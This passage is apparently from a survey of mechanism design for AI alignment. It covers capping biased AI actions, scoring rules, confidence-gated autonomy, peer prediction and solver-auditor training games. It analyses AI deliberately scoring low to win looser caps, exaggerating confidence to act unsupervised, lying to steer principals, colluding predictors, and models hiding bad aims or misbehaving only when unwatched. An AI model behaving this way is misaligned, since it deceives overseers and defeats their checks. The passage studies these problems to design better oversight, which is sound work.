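$$v = -(a-\theta)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad u = -(a-\theta-b)^2,$$

so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The AI's ability $c$ is the highest action it can take, and the designer can impose a cap $\bar a$, such as a spending limit. The AI then chooses whichever is lowest of $\theta + b$, $c$ and $\bar a$.

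A cap stops the AI from overshooting when the state is high, but if it is too tight the AI can't respond properly to the highest states. For an AI with a known bias, the best cap is $1-b$, so a more biased AI should get a tighter one. But an AI can always get a lower score than it deserves, and it will do so if the lower score brings a looser cap. Honest scoring therefore requires that the cap never fall as the score rises. Whether the best caps meet this requirement depends on how bias changes with ability:

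| | Less able AI ($c=0.8$) | Abler AI ($c=1$) | Can the abler AI gain by scoring low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler AI is less biased | Bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 | Bias 0.2, best cap 0.8 | No, its cap would tighten from 0.8 to 0.6 |
| Abler AI is more biased | Bias 0.2, best cap 0.8 | Bias 0.4, best cap 0.6 | Yes, its cap would loosen from 0.6 to 0.8 |

If the more capable AI is less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew which AI she had, because the less capable AI would prefer the looser cap but cannot pass the harder test required to get it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this holds whenever bias falls as capability rises.

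If the more capable AI is also the more biased one, testing is useless, and the designer's best option is to impose the same cap whatever the score. With the two AIs in the table equally likely, that cap is $1-\sqrt{(0.2^2+0.4^2)/2}$, or about 0.68. The human's expected loss is then 0.055, compared with 0.052 if she knew which AI she had and 0.073 if she imposed no cap. In this example, a single cap therefore provides most of the benefit of a reliable test.

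Bias may also rise with ability and then fall. In that case, the designer sets one cap for a middle range of scores and loosens it for AIs that show enough ability to be in the well-aligned group.

The result that testing is useless depends on the designer having only permissions to offer. Under the general theorem, if there are finitely many levels of ability, a designer with unlimited rewards could offer a bonus for high scores that is large enough that no AI would gain by underperforming. She could then correct each AI's bias by deducting $2b$ from its reward for every unit of $a$, which makes $a=\theta$ its best choice. Labs that respond to a high score only with restrictions have given up the use of such rewards.

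Another strong assumption is that a model's ability exactly determines its bias, and that the designer knows how. If equally capable models can have different aims, testing their ability gives her less information about their bias. The theory also leaves open whether more capable models are more or less biased.

### Average alignment and certainty about bias

One training method might leave a small bias on average but a lot of doubt about any particular model, while another might leave a larger bias that the developer understands well. To compare such methods, Bergemann and colleagues assume that every AI is fully able and that only its bias is uncertain, with mean $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma^2$. They call a low variance "interpretability". Here the word refers to how sure the designer is about the bias, not to whether anyone understands the model's inner workings.

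If the AI acts freely, the human's expected loss is $\bar b^2+\sigma^2$, so a reduction in variance is worth exactly as much as an equal reduction in the square of the mean bias. If the designer can restrict the AI's actions, her best choice is a single cap at

$$\bar a^* = 1 - \sqrt{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2},$$

provided that no possible bias is above this cap. Offering the AI a choice of permissions would not help, because every type can pass for every other.

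*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also treats an AI's alignment and ability as uncertain, but examines when it is rational to delegate to the AI at all. The answer can depend on whether the human can set a cap. Without any AI, the human's best fixed action is 1/2, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. An AI with a known bias of 0.31 would cause an expected loss of 0.096 if it acted freely, so the human should not delegate to it. The best cap reduces that loss to 0.056, which makes delegating better than acting without the AI.

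The cap also makes uncertainty about the AI's bias less harmful, because it limits the damage when the bias turns out to be high and leaves the AI mostly free when it turns out to be low. The designer can therefore accept a less predictable AI in return for a lower average bias. In one of the paper's numerical examples, she chooses from a range of training methods that trade mean bias against uncertainty. If the AI will act freely, she picks a mean bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. If she can impose the best cap, she picks a mean of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20.

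More uncertainty about the bias can even reduce the loss. If the bias is equally likely to take either of two values around a mean of 0.31, the loss rises from 0.0564 under certainty to 0.0580 at a standard deviation of 0.22, then falls to about 0.0575 at the largest standard deviation the formula covers. The drop is tiny and no reason to value ignorance, because the loss is still higher than under certainty.

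More important for a developer, better alignment and greater certainty about the AI's bias each make the other more valuable. The designer sets a looser cap for a better-aligned AI, and the more freedom the AI has, the more the designer gains from being sure about its bias. If the AI acts freely regardless, this effect disappears.

The exact figures depend on squared losses and on a bias that always pushes the action upwards. A cap would help much less if the AI might err in either direction.

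### Does an AI system have preferences?

All these results assume that the agent has a payoff function $u[t]$. Bergemann and colleagues give three defenses of attributing preferences to an AI. One is that an AI literally has preferences, which are whatever its training has reinforced, even if nobody knows what that is.

The metaphorical reading treats preferences as only a summary of coherent choices, so it needs evidence that the choices are coherent. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and others, in which GPT models' choices in allocation problems often passed standard tests of economic rationality. They also cite a 2025 study by Mazeika and others, in which larger models' choices between pairs of options fitted a utility function better than smaller models' choices did.

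The remaining defence is that a capable agent should have consistent preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the item it started with and less money. Bergemann and colleagues predict that strong future AI systems competing in markets will avoid such losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the premise, rejecting expected utility theory as a standard for either people or AI.

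According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026), Morris has conceded that AIs are not rational and are "just algorithms at work", but thinks that treating them as rational may still help people predict and control them. In the same report, Helen Qu of the Flatiron Institute questioned the assumption that AI models will respond to incentives at all. Qu would use mechanism design as one layer of defence alongside interpretability, regulation and training.

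Bergemann and colleagues partly answer this doubt. If developers retrain or withdraw the models they catch misbehaving and keep the others, they select for models that misbehave only when nobody is watching, even if the models do not understand the rules or plan anything. This explains how a model can behave as if it were responding to incentives, but only to those under which it was selected. It gives much less reason to expect the model to respond correctly to new rewards that the designer announces at deployment.

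Researchers can study misaligned delegation without assuming that the agent has preferences. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) treats a personal AI agent as a function from context and prices to recommendations. It counts the agent as misaligned if the agent recommends more expensive things to users it infers are rich when they have not asked for this, or have asked it not to. This kind of test can detect bias in anything that produces recommendations, but a designer who wants to know how large a reward would remove the bias needs something like a payoff function.

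The payoffs would also have to stay fixed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent keeps learning after its principal has handed over authority. A type the agent reported truthfully before deployment may therefore be wrong a few months later, and the model has no step where the agent could correct it.

### What the designer has to know and be able to do

The designer needs to know what each possible type of AI wants, even though she does not need to know which type she faces. In the auditing example, a reward for flagging works only if it is between 3 and 4. Below 3, the AI passes fraudulent accounts, and above 4, it flags clean ones. The theorems also guarantee nothing if the AI's true type is not among those the designer thought possible.

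The designer also has to keep her promises. Once the strong type in the example with L and H has passed the test, she knows that it can do H. She could then ban L, demand H and withhold the reward, which would leave the strong type with −3. If it expects this, it will fail the test on purpose. A designer who loses nothing by giving rewards has no reason to withhold the 3.1, but she may have other reasons to break a promise. For example, if an agent honestly reveals bad aims, she will want to retrain it.

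Even a lab's sincere promise may not convince an AI system. Potham (2026) notes in *Making Credible Deals With AI* that a lab controls an AI's training data, the results its tools return and everything else it sees while running, so as far as the AI can tell, a signed contract might be a forgery or part of a test. Potham proposes several ways to make deals credible but is unsure how well they would resist tampering. The alternative is to manage without commitment. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies a principal who tests an AI before relying on it, and finds that without commitment, testing can help only if the AI's memory is imperfect.

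Commitment also stops the designer from correcting her mistakes. Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, an economist's response to the paper, objects that the designer's beliefs are fixed and that nobody in the model can revise the rules. It contrasts this with local electricity markets, in which prices adjust every few minutes and an operator can change the rules when conditions change. Bergemann and colleagues agree that their model is static and call for a dynamic version. But in such a version, an agent that expects the designer to revise the rules based on what she learns will have a reason to hide things from her.

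The assumption of unlimited rewards is easier to defend for AI systems than for people. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, observe that what people own and their freedom to walk away limit how heavily they can be penalised, whereas an AI's provider writes its training objective and decides how heavily to penalise misconduct. This supports the assumption during training, but it is less clear whether a deployed system would value anything the designer could offer it. Large rewards also depend on tests that agents cannot fake. If an evaluator mistook a failed attempt for H one time in ten, a reward of 3.1 would be worth 0.31 on average to the weak type, which would then have a reason to try.

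Finally, the behaviour the designer wants need only be one equilibrium among several. This is a mild assumption for a single agent, which has nobody to collude with, because other equilibria exist only where the agent is indifferent between two courses of action. With a reward of exactly 3 for H, the strong type would be indifferent between coming forward and hiding, and an extra 0.1 would make it prefer to come forward.

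## How can honest reports from models and human raters be rewarded?

In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, a designer who can observe only the state of the world can still reward an AI for predicting it accurately. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known reward of this kind in 1950 for weather forecasts.

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the probability it reported and what then happened. The rule is *proper* if the forecaster expects its highest score from reporting its true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected score. Brier's rule gives a score of $-(r-\omega)^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability and $\omega$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the event has a 70% chance expects

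$$-0.7(1-r)^2 - 0.3r^2 = -(r-0.7)^2 - 0.21.$$

The agent can't change the last term, and the other term is highest at $r = 0.7$. The agent's expected score is −0.21 if it reports 70%, −0.25 if it reports 90% and −0.30 if it reports 100%. If the penalty were the distance between $r$ and $\omega$ instead of the squared distance, the agent would expect to lose $0.7 - 0.4r$, and would do best by claiming to be certain.

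### When a forecast changes the outcome

This calculation treats the 70% as fixed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast cannot affect the event. Public forecasts often do. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $r$ that a bank will fail, and worried customers respond by withdrawing money, which makes the true probability $0.2 + 0.5r$. Only a forecast of 40% would match the true probability after it is published, and its expected Brier score is −0.24. If the forecaster instead announces 0%, the bank fails with probability 20% and the expected score is −0.20, so the forecaster does best by announcing 0% even though it doesn't believe that number.

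An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when the true probability $p$ is close to 0 or 1. A forecaster who can influence the outcome therefore gains by making it more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the reports with the highest expected scores generally don't match such a forecaster's beliefs. If the forecaster's influence is limited, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the highest-scoring report as close to honest as she likes, but only for questions with two possible outcomes.

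The designer could instead ask for a separate forecast for each action she might take, but an expert can then gain by lying about one action to steer her towards another. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Action A succeeds with probability 50% and action B with probability 25%, and the designer takes whichever has the better forecast. If the expert is honest, she chooses A and the expert expects a Brier score of −0.25. If the expert claims that A has only a 20% chance, she chooses B, and the expert's honest forecast for B earns an expected score of about −0.19, a better score. She never tries A, so she doesn't discover the lie. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single expert if the designer always takes the action that looks best.

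The problem does not arise if the principal can observe what she needs to evaluate the advice no matter what she does. For example, someone advised on whether to carry an umbrella can check whether it rained even if she ignored the advice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring such a recommendation by how valuable following it would have been in the conditions that occurred.

### Selling the expert shares in the result

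*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers a principal who asks an expert to recommend an action and predict its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, then pays the expert according to the prediction and the result. The paper proves that, as far as the decision is concerned, she can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest only about which action is best for her and how much value she should expect from it. If she also rewards accuracy about the variance, or about the chance of a particular outcome, the expert will favour actions with predictable results.

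They also prove that every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project, at prices that don't depend on the action. Suppose that a share pays $1 per unit of value and that the price rises with each purchase, so that $q$ shares cost $q^2/2$ dollars. If the best action has an expected value of 6, the expert buys shares until the price reaches $6. It pays $18 for six shares and expects $36 back, an expected gain of $18. With an action worth 4, its expected gain would be only $8. The expert therefore recommends the better action, and the number of shares it buys reveals the expected value. But it would buy six shares whether the action was certain to produce 6 or equally likely to produce 0 or 12.

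When a principal consults several experts, she must not let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from its failure has a reason to give bad advice. She also cannot generally pay experts as a prediction market does, according to how much their evidence changes her mind.

In a comment on the reading group that Hudson announced in 2022, Oesterheld applied the result to AI systems that both predict and act. He noted that even a system that only answers questions influences the world if people read its answers. The result is difficult to apply to alignment because the principal has to state and measure what she values, which brings back the problem of the incomplete contract. Hudson adds that an action might change what the principal values or her ability to report it honestly.

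There are two ways to get fuller forecasts. In the first, proposed by Chen, Kash and co-authors, the principal chooses an action at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the expert's score by the probability of the action she took. The score for an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100, so the expert has as much reason to be accurate about it as about any other. But the principal must sometimes take actions she believes are terrible.

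Hudson instead uses two or more predictors and scores each by how much it beats the others. If the principal chooses a more predictable action, all the predictors become more accurate by the same amount, so none of them gains. The principal chooses between actions using the most favourable forecast for each. Suppose two predictors both claim that action A has a 20% chance of success, when their honest forecast is 50%. Either can switch to 50%, which leads the principal to choose A, and can then expect to beat the other by 0.09. Hudson proves that this scoring induces honesty about the action the principal takes, and that only zero-sum scores can do so among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all predictors alike.

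In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, zero-sum training improved both the forecasts and the principal's results, while ordinary training produced models that steered her towards predictable actions. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. If both predictors wanted B for reasons of their own, they could both understate A and still score zero, as they would if they were honest.

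### When confidence earns autonomy

A coding agent might have to state its confidence before changing a program, and be free to act alone only if the number is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that such an agent cannot fully meet three conditions at once:

- **Helpfulness:** it always chooses the action with the highest task reward.
- **Calibration:** its stated confidence in each action equals the true probability of success.
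- **Autonomy:** it acts on every task without human approval.

The agent's payoff from reporting confidence $r$ when its true chance of success is $p$ is

$$w_C\,S(r,p) + w_A\,q(r)\,R.$$

$S$ is a strictly proper score, $q(r)$ is the probability of approval, $R$ is the task reward, and $w_C$ and $w_A$ are the weights on calibration and autonomy. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of success and needs to report 90% to be allowed to act. Under the Brier score, exaggerating lowers its expected reward by $0.04\,w_C$, while approval raises it by $w_A R$. The agent will exaggerate unless $w_C$ is at least 25 times $w_A R$.

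The agent can meet any two of the conditions. It can report 70% confidence and wait for permission, exaggerate its confidence and act, or switch to an easier version of the task that it is at least 90% sure of completing.

A principal who knows the size of this incentive can offset it by raising the approval threshold. Suppose $w_C$ is exactly 25 times $w_A R$, and she wants the agent to act alone whenever its true chance is at least 70%. If she sets the threshold at 90%, an agent with a true chance between 70% and 90% will exaggerate to reach it, while an agent below 70% would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from approval. She approves exactly the tasks she wants to, even though many of the reports are false. Lovén and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind is optimal under the Brier score if the task reward is constant and the incentive to exaggerate is not too large.

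The proof assumes that the agent knows its exact chance of success, that the principal doesn't, and that on some tasks even the best action's chance of success is below the threshold. The agent must also be calibrated on every task. An agent that was 99% sure of half its tasks and 85% sure of the rest could report 92% every time and clear a 90% threshold on all of them. Comparing its average confidence with its average success would not reveal the misreporting.

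The designer can use only a scoring rule and an approval rule. If she could also pay the agent, for each refusal, exactly what approval would have been worth to it, the agent would have no reason to exaggerate. Such compensation requires knowing how much the decision is worth to the agent. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a similar problem, in which an expert has a direct interest in the decision that its forecast will influence.

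Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate critic, which gets no reward for autonomy, report the confidence. The critic must know as much about the chance of success as the agent does. Another option is to require the agent to hand difficult tasks to a trusted person or a more capable system. Either way, the agent gives up autonomy on those tasks.

The researchers also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 mathematical, factual and coding tasks. The model wrote up to 32 answers to each, and a program selected the one with the highest payoff. The researchers calculated the confidence in each answer from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own text. Without a bonus for reporting confidence above a threshold, selecting from 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as calibration, the penalty was 41% higher than with selection alone. When the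 threshold was 0.7, about 66% of the selected reports on hard tasks were between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Because the bonus was part of the formula that selected the answers, the experiment confirms that such a payoff favours exaggeration, but doesn't test whether a model would learn to exaggerate during training.

### Rewarding reports that nobody can check

When there is no outcome to score a report against, or nobody can tell which answer is right, peer prediction scores the report by comparing it with someone else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005.

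Suppose two raters judge whether an AI system's answers are good. Half of the answers are good, and each rater's impression is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. A rater who thinks an answer is good expects the other to agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If the designer pays for agreement and the other rater is honest, a rater maximizes their expected pay by reporting honestly.

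But both raters could also say "good" every time and always agree. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes this weakness and adds that the method works only if the raters' impressions are statistically related. If one rater's impression carries no information about the other's, honesty brings no advantage.

The correlated agreement mechanism, which Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed for yes-or-no judgments, removes the reward for always saying "good". It takes the rate at which raters agree on the same answer and subtracts the rate at which they agree when judging different answers. Honest raters then earn $0.68 - 0.50 = 0.18$ on average, and raters who always say "good" earn $1 - 1 = 0$. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) proves that agents using certain learning algorithms converge to honesty under this mechanism. This result is useful for AI systems, which may learn from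 rewards without working out an equilibrium. However, two raters who both swapped "good" and "bad" would also earn 0.18.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend the idea to written answers. A language model acting as the "expert" estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, first without and then with another participant's answer $A_s$ to the same question. The participant who wrote $A_s$ earns

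$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

If $A_s$ raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 20%, the author of $A_s$ earns $\log 2$. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in a large enough group drawn from the same population.

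Researchers tested the method in training by first fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores, without telling it which answers were correct. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. This training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training, and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

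Small experts also did better in evaluation. The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct judging | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the other participant's answer, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. The method therefore looks most useful when no capable judge is available, although the 7-billion-parameter judge still did best overall in this test.

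The results also varied by subject. Average peer-prediction scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across mathematical domains, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. In another test, a 360-million-parameter expert gave an honest version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a higher score than a deceptive version on 79% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance.

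Deceptive participants can also outscore honest ones when there are enough of them. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, this happened whenever at least half the group was deceptive. A much smaller expert was more resistant, but Qiu and colleagues have no guarantee against collusion. Even without collusion, the method can reward mistakes that models share because they learned from similar data, since it rewards answers that help predict other answers.

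The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks respondents to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to train models not to simply agree with the user. Honesty earns more on average, but not on every question. If respondents expect half the answers to agree with the user but 90% do, a model that always agrees earns about 0.59, while one that answers honestly, and so agrees 90% of the time, has an expected reward of only 0.37. Training also has no effect when all of a model's sampled answers are the same, because they all earn the same reward, so a model that already agrees with the user every time would learn nothing.

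*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) evaluates a worker's reports without using other respondents. The method collects repeated reports from the same worker on a task and compares them with reports on new tasks to measure how much information about the task the reports preserve. This can expose careless or generic answers, but consistent answers can still be false.

### Paying human raters

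The people whose comparisons train language models may also answer carelessly or dishonestly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model a rater as choosing how much effort to put in and whether to tell the truth. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have: *uninformed equilibrium incompatibility*, which concerns equilibria in which raters answer without informing themselves; *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility*, which concerns honesty given what raters believe about one another; and *effort competitiveness*, which concerns the incentive to work hard. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove has all three.

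The earlier example with two raters shows why the payments must meet a separate condition to ensure that raters make an effort. A rater who reads the answers and reports honestly earns, on average, 0.18 points more than one who says "good" without reading. If she needs more than 9 cents to make reading worth the effort, the designer has to pay more than 50 cents per point.

Raters often have to rank several responses, which reduces a detailed opinion to an order. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay each rater according to a score, the number of pairs she orders the same way as a randomly chosen peer. They prove that an honest ranking gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other ranking. The proof covers a broad class of models of how people rank, including classical ones in which each person's ranking is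 a noisy version of a shared order.

A rater who cares how the model turns out has another reason to lie. Suppose Ada prefers response X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to W, while two other raters agree with her except that they put Y above X. If each of them compares every pair, Y wins eight comparisons and X wins seven. The standard training method, which favours the response that wins most often, therefore puts Y first. But if Ada falsely says that Z and W are also better than Y, Y's total drops to six while X's stays at seven, so X comes first even though most of the raters prefer Y.

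If raters are paid for agreement, this lie costs Ada money, because the number of pairs on which she agrees with each of the others falls from five to three, out of six. The lost pay will deter her if it matters more to her than the model's behaviour. But if she knows what the others think, she can earn more than she would by being honest if she copies their ranking and agrees on all six pairs. The developer would then not learn that she prefers X.

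## Can AI systems be paid to check one another?

Rewarding raters for agreement can give them a reason to copy one another. A designer can instead reward one AI system for finding another's mistakes and penalise the system that made them. Economists have studied similar incentives for police and offenders since the 1960s.

In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) asked how much the public should spend on catching offenders and how it should punish them. In his model, a person breaks the law if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the punishment. A 30% chance of losing 8 deters an offence worth 2, because the expected penalty is 2.4. A 3% chance of losing 80 has the same expected penalty and needs far fewer police. In a later lecture, Becker added that people who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the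 punishment, and that the state must take into account the risk of punishing innocent people.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this model to pairs of AI models, a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that checks the answers. The solver's offence might be a persuasive but wrong answer. They assume only that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, not that the solver thinks about rewards.

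A supervisor needs audits because it usually can't see everything its agents do. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) explain why in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. A model that divides a task among other models receives their results, but not everything they read or how they reached their answers. It could read their full records, but it can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and reading everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. Rauba and colleagues therefore argue that the delegating model faces the same two problems as an employer. An agent may hide what it is like before it gets the job (adverse selection), or hide what it does afterwards (moral hazard). An AI that conceals bad aims until it is deployed is a case of adverse selection, and one that quietly works against its instructions after deployment is a case of moral hazard.

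### The solver and the auditor

In Becker's model, an offender faces a fixed chance of detection. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues study, this chance depends on an auditor with incentives of its own. The solver either behaves well or misbehaves, and the auditor decides whether to audit without knowing which. An audit always reveals whether the solver misbehaved.

Misbehaving gives the solver a gain $g$, but costs it $d$ if there is an audit. Here $d$ is the penalty gap, the difference between the solver's reward for a good verdict and its reward for a bad one. The auditor pays $k$ for each audit, earns $c$ if it catches misbehaviour, and loses a further $f$ if it raised a false alarm. If the solver behaves well with probability $p$ and the auditor audits with probability $q$, then

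$$\text{solver's net gain from misbehaving} = g - qd,$$
$$\text{auditor's average gain from an audit} = (1-p)c - pf - k.$$

Suppose the catch reward is 10, an audit costs 1, a false alarm costs 2, misbehaviour is worth 2 and the penalty gap is 8. If the solver always behaved well, the auditor would lose 3 on every audit and would stop auditing. The solver would then gain 2 by misbehaving. But once it always misbehaved, each audit would earn 9, so the auditor would start again, and the solver would lose 6 by misbehaving. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both are indifferent. Setting both expressions to zero gives

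$$q^* = \frac{g}{d} = \frac{2}{8} = 25\%, \qquad p^* = \frac{c-k}{c+f} = \frac{9}{12} = 75\%.$$

The table shows what happens if the designer changes one number and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Solver behaves well | Auditor audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% |
| Penalty gap rises from 8 to 16 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Gain from misbehaviour rises from 2 to 4 | 75% | 50% |
| Catch reward rises from 10 to 22 | 87.5% | 25% |
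| Audit cost rises from 1 to 4 | 50% | 25% |

Doubling the penalty gap halves the amount of auditing but does not change the solver's behaviour. It also raises the share of tasks where the solver misbehaves undetected from about 19% to 22%. To improve the solver's behaviour, the designer has to change the auditor's payoffs.

Economists already knew this result as the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments with people, heavier penalties did reduce inspection, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. Agarwal and colleagues therefore judge a set of rewards by what trained models do under it.

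They also argue for changing the rewards during training. The human designer would most like the solver to behave well without any audits, but no fixed rewards can make that an equilibrium while misbehaviour still increases the solver's reward. She also can't rely on reaching the mixed equilibrium, because models that learn gradually may circle around it without settling. But gradual learning also means that the solver needs time to learn to exploit a lax auditor, and she can change the rewards in the meantime to keep the pair near the outcome she wants.

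### Training a coder and its auditor

Agarwal and colleagues tested this idea with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that writes programs. For each task, the solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail, or abstained. The benchmark's own tests determined whether the program was correct.

The researchers scored every outcome from the human's point of view. A correct program was worth 1, a wrong program that the auditor caught 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an uncaught error −1. Training used separate rewards, which came from eight profiles. Under the default profile, the solver received 1 for a correct program, −1 for a caught error, and 0.1 for either an abstention or an uncaught error. The auditor received 1 for a catch and −1 for a false alarm. Other profiles raised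 the solver's reward for abstaining to 0.55, its penalty for a caught error to 1.8, or the auditor's reward for a catch to 1.7.

Training lasted 80 rounds. In each round, a controller picked a profile, and the solver and then the auditor each trained for 75 steps. The controller measured the human's score on separate tasks and used it to choose the next profile, favouring profiles that had recently led to high scores but still trying the others.

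Before training, 61.9% of the solver's responses to 200 validation tasks were wrong programs, which the researchers call hallucinations. The table compares the adaptive method with three baselines.

| Method | Auditor trained? | Rewards | Hallucinations after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Yes | A profile chosen each round | 28.6% |
| Fixed default | Yes | The default profile throughout | 59.8% |
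| Fixed binary | Yes | 1 or 0, with no penalties | 60.8% |
| Solver only | No | 1 for a correct program, otherwise 0 | 62.2% |

The adaptive method's rate is 52% lower than the best baseline's, the fixed default. On 400 programming-contest problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it hallucinated on 56.75% of tasks, 32% lower than the fixed-binary method's 84.00%.

With fixed default rewards, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time after 46 rounds, much as the theory predicts. As the solver improved, there were fewer errors to catch, and the auditor was not penalized for staying silent about an error.

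The solver collapsed in a different way when the researchers trained it without an auditor and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It abstained on 97.5% of the validation tasks and on all 400 LiveCodeBench problems, which almost eliminated hallucinations but made it useless. Under these rewards, attempting a task has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above 10%, so the solver had probably got stuck abstaining when it could have earned more by attempting some tasks.

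The adaptive solver also abstained often, but mostly on tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the validation tasks it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 99% and 85%. The untrained model hallucinated on a similar share of LiveCodeBench problems (85.25%), so most of the improvement there seems to have come from abstaining selectively rather than from writing better programs. Abstaining also hurt the adaptive solver's results on LiveCodeBench, where it solved fewer problems than the fixed-binary solver and its overall score from the human's point of view was below even the untrained model's.

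It is less clear that the controller's choices made the difference. The controller used each of the eight profiles 8 to 11 times over the 80 rounds, about what random choice would give, and none of the baselines varied the rewards at random. The solver-only runs also didn't penalize wrong programs, although the benchmark's tests could have been used to do so without an auditor. Each method had only one full training run. In a separate comparison, results were better when the profile changed half as often, with longer training between changes, and worse when it changed twice as often.

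The auditor's contribution to the improvement was modest. The two untrained models scored −0.05 together, and the two trained models scored 0.21. Pairing the trained solver with the untrained auditor gave 0.18, while pairing the untrained solver with the trained auditor gave 0.09. The auditor's tests were also a poor guide for repairs. When the adaptive solver revised its programs in response to them, it fixed 10 and broke 13.

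### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox of penalties depends on an auditor that audits only when it expects to gain. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) instead study a principal who announces audit probabilities in advance and keeps to them. The agents apply for benefits or loans and may claim to qualify for more than they do. The principal prepares for the worst equilibrium among the agents rather than the most honest one.

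In one example, half of the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and anyone the principal catches falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. An applicant entitled to 1 gains 1 by lying, so auditing more than 25% of claims for 2 makes everyone honest. At exactly 25%, applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all lie. The principal then gets 0.25 per applicant, but she could get almost 1.875 by auditing slightly more.

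Das and colleagues prove that heavier penalties and cheaper audits can never hurt this principal. If the penalty doubles, she can halve the audit rate and get the same deterrence at lower cost. Commitment would also help in the solver-auditor example. If the designer fixed the audit rate just above 25%, the solver would always behave well, instead of 75% of the time, with almost no extra auditing. But with nothing to catch, the auditor would lose 3 on each audit, so catch rewards wouldn't give it a reason to keep auditing. The designer would have to select answers for audit herself, for instance with a program that picks them at random.

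She would also need spare auditing capacity. In the benefits example, if everyone is honest, only half the applicants claim 2, so auditing a quarter of those claims requires auditing one applicant in eight. But Das and colleagues show that if the budget covers no more than one applicant in four, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone claims 2. Each applicant's chance of being audited is then too low to give anyone a reason to be the first to tell the truth.

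### Using one agent to discipline another

One agent can help a designer control another without inspecting its work. When Bergemann and colleagues extend their framework to several agents, an agent's type includes its beliefs about the others as well as its own aims and abilities. If different types have different beliefs, the designer can use each agent's report to check another's. This extends peer prediction to reports about aims and abilities.

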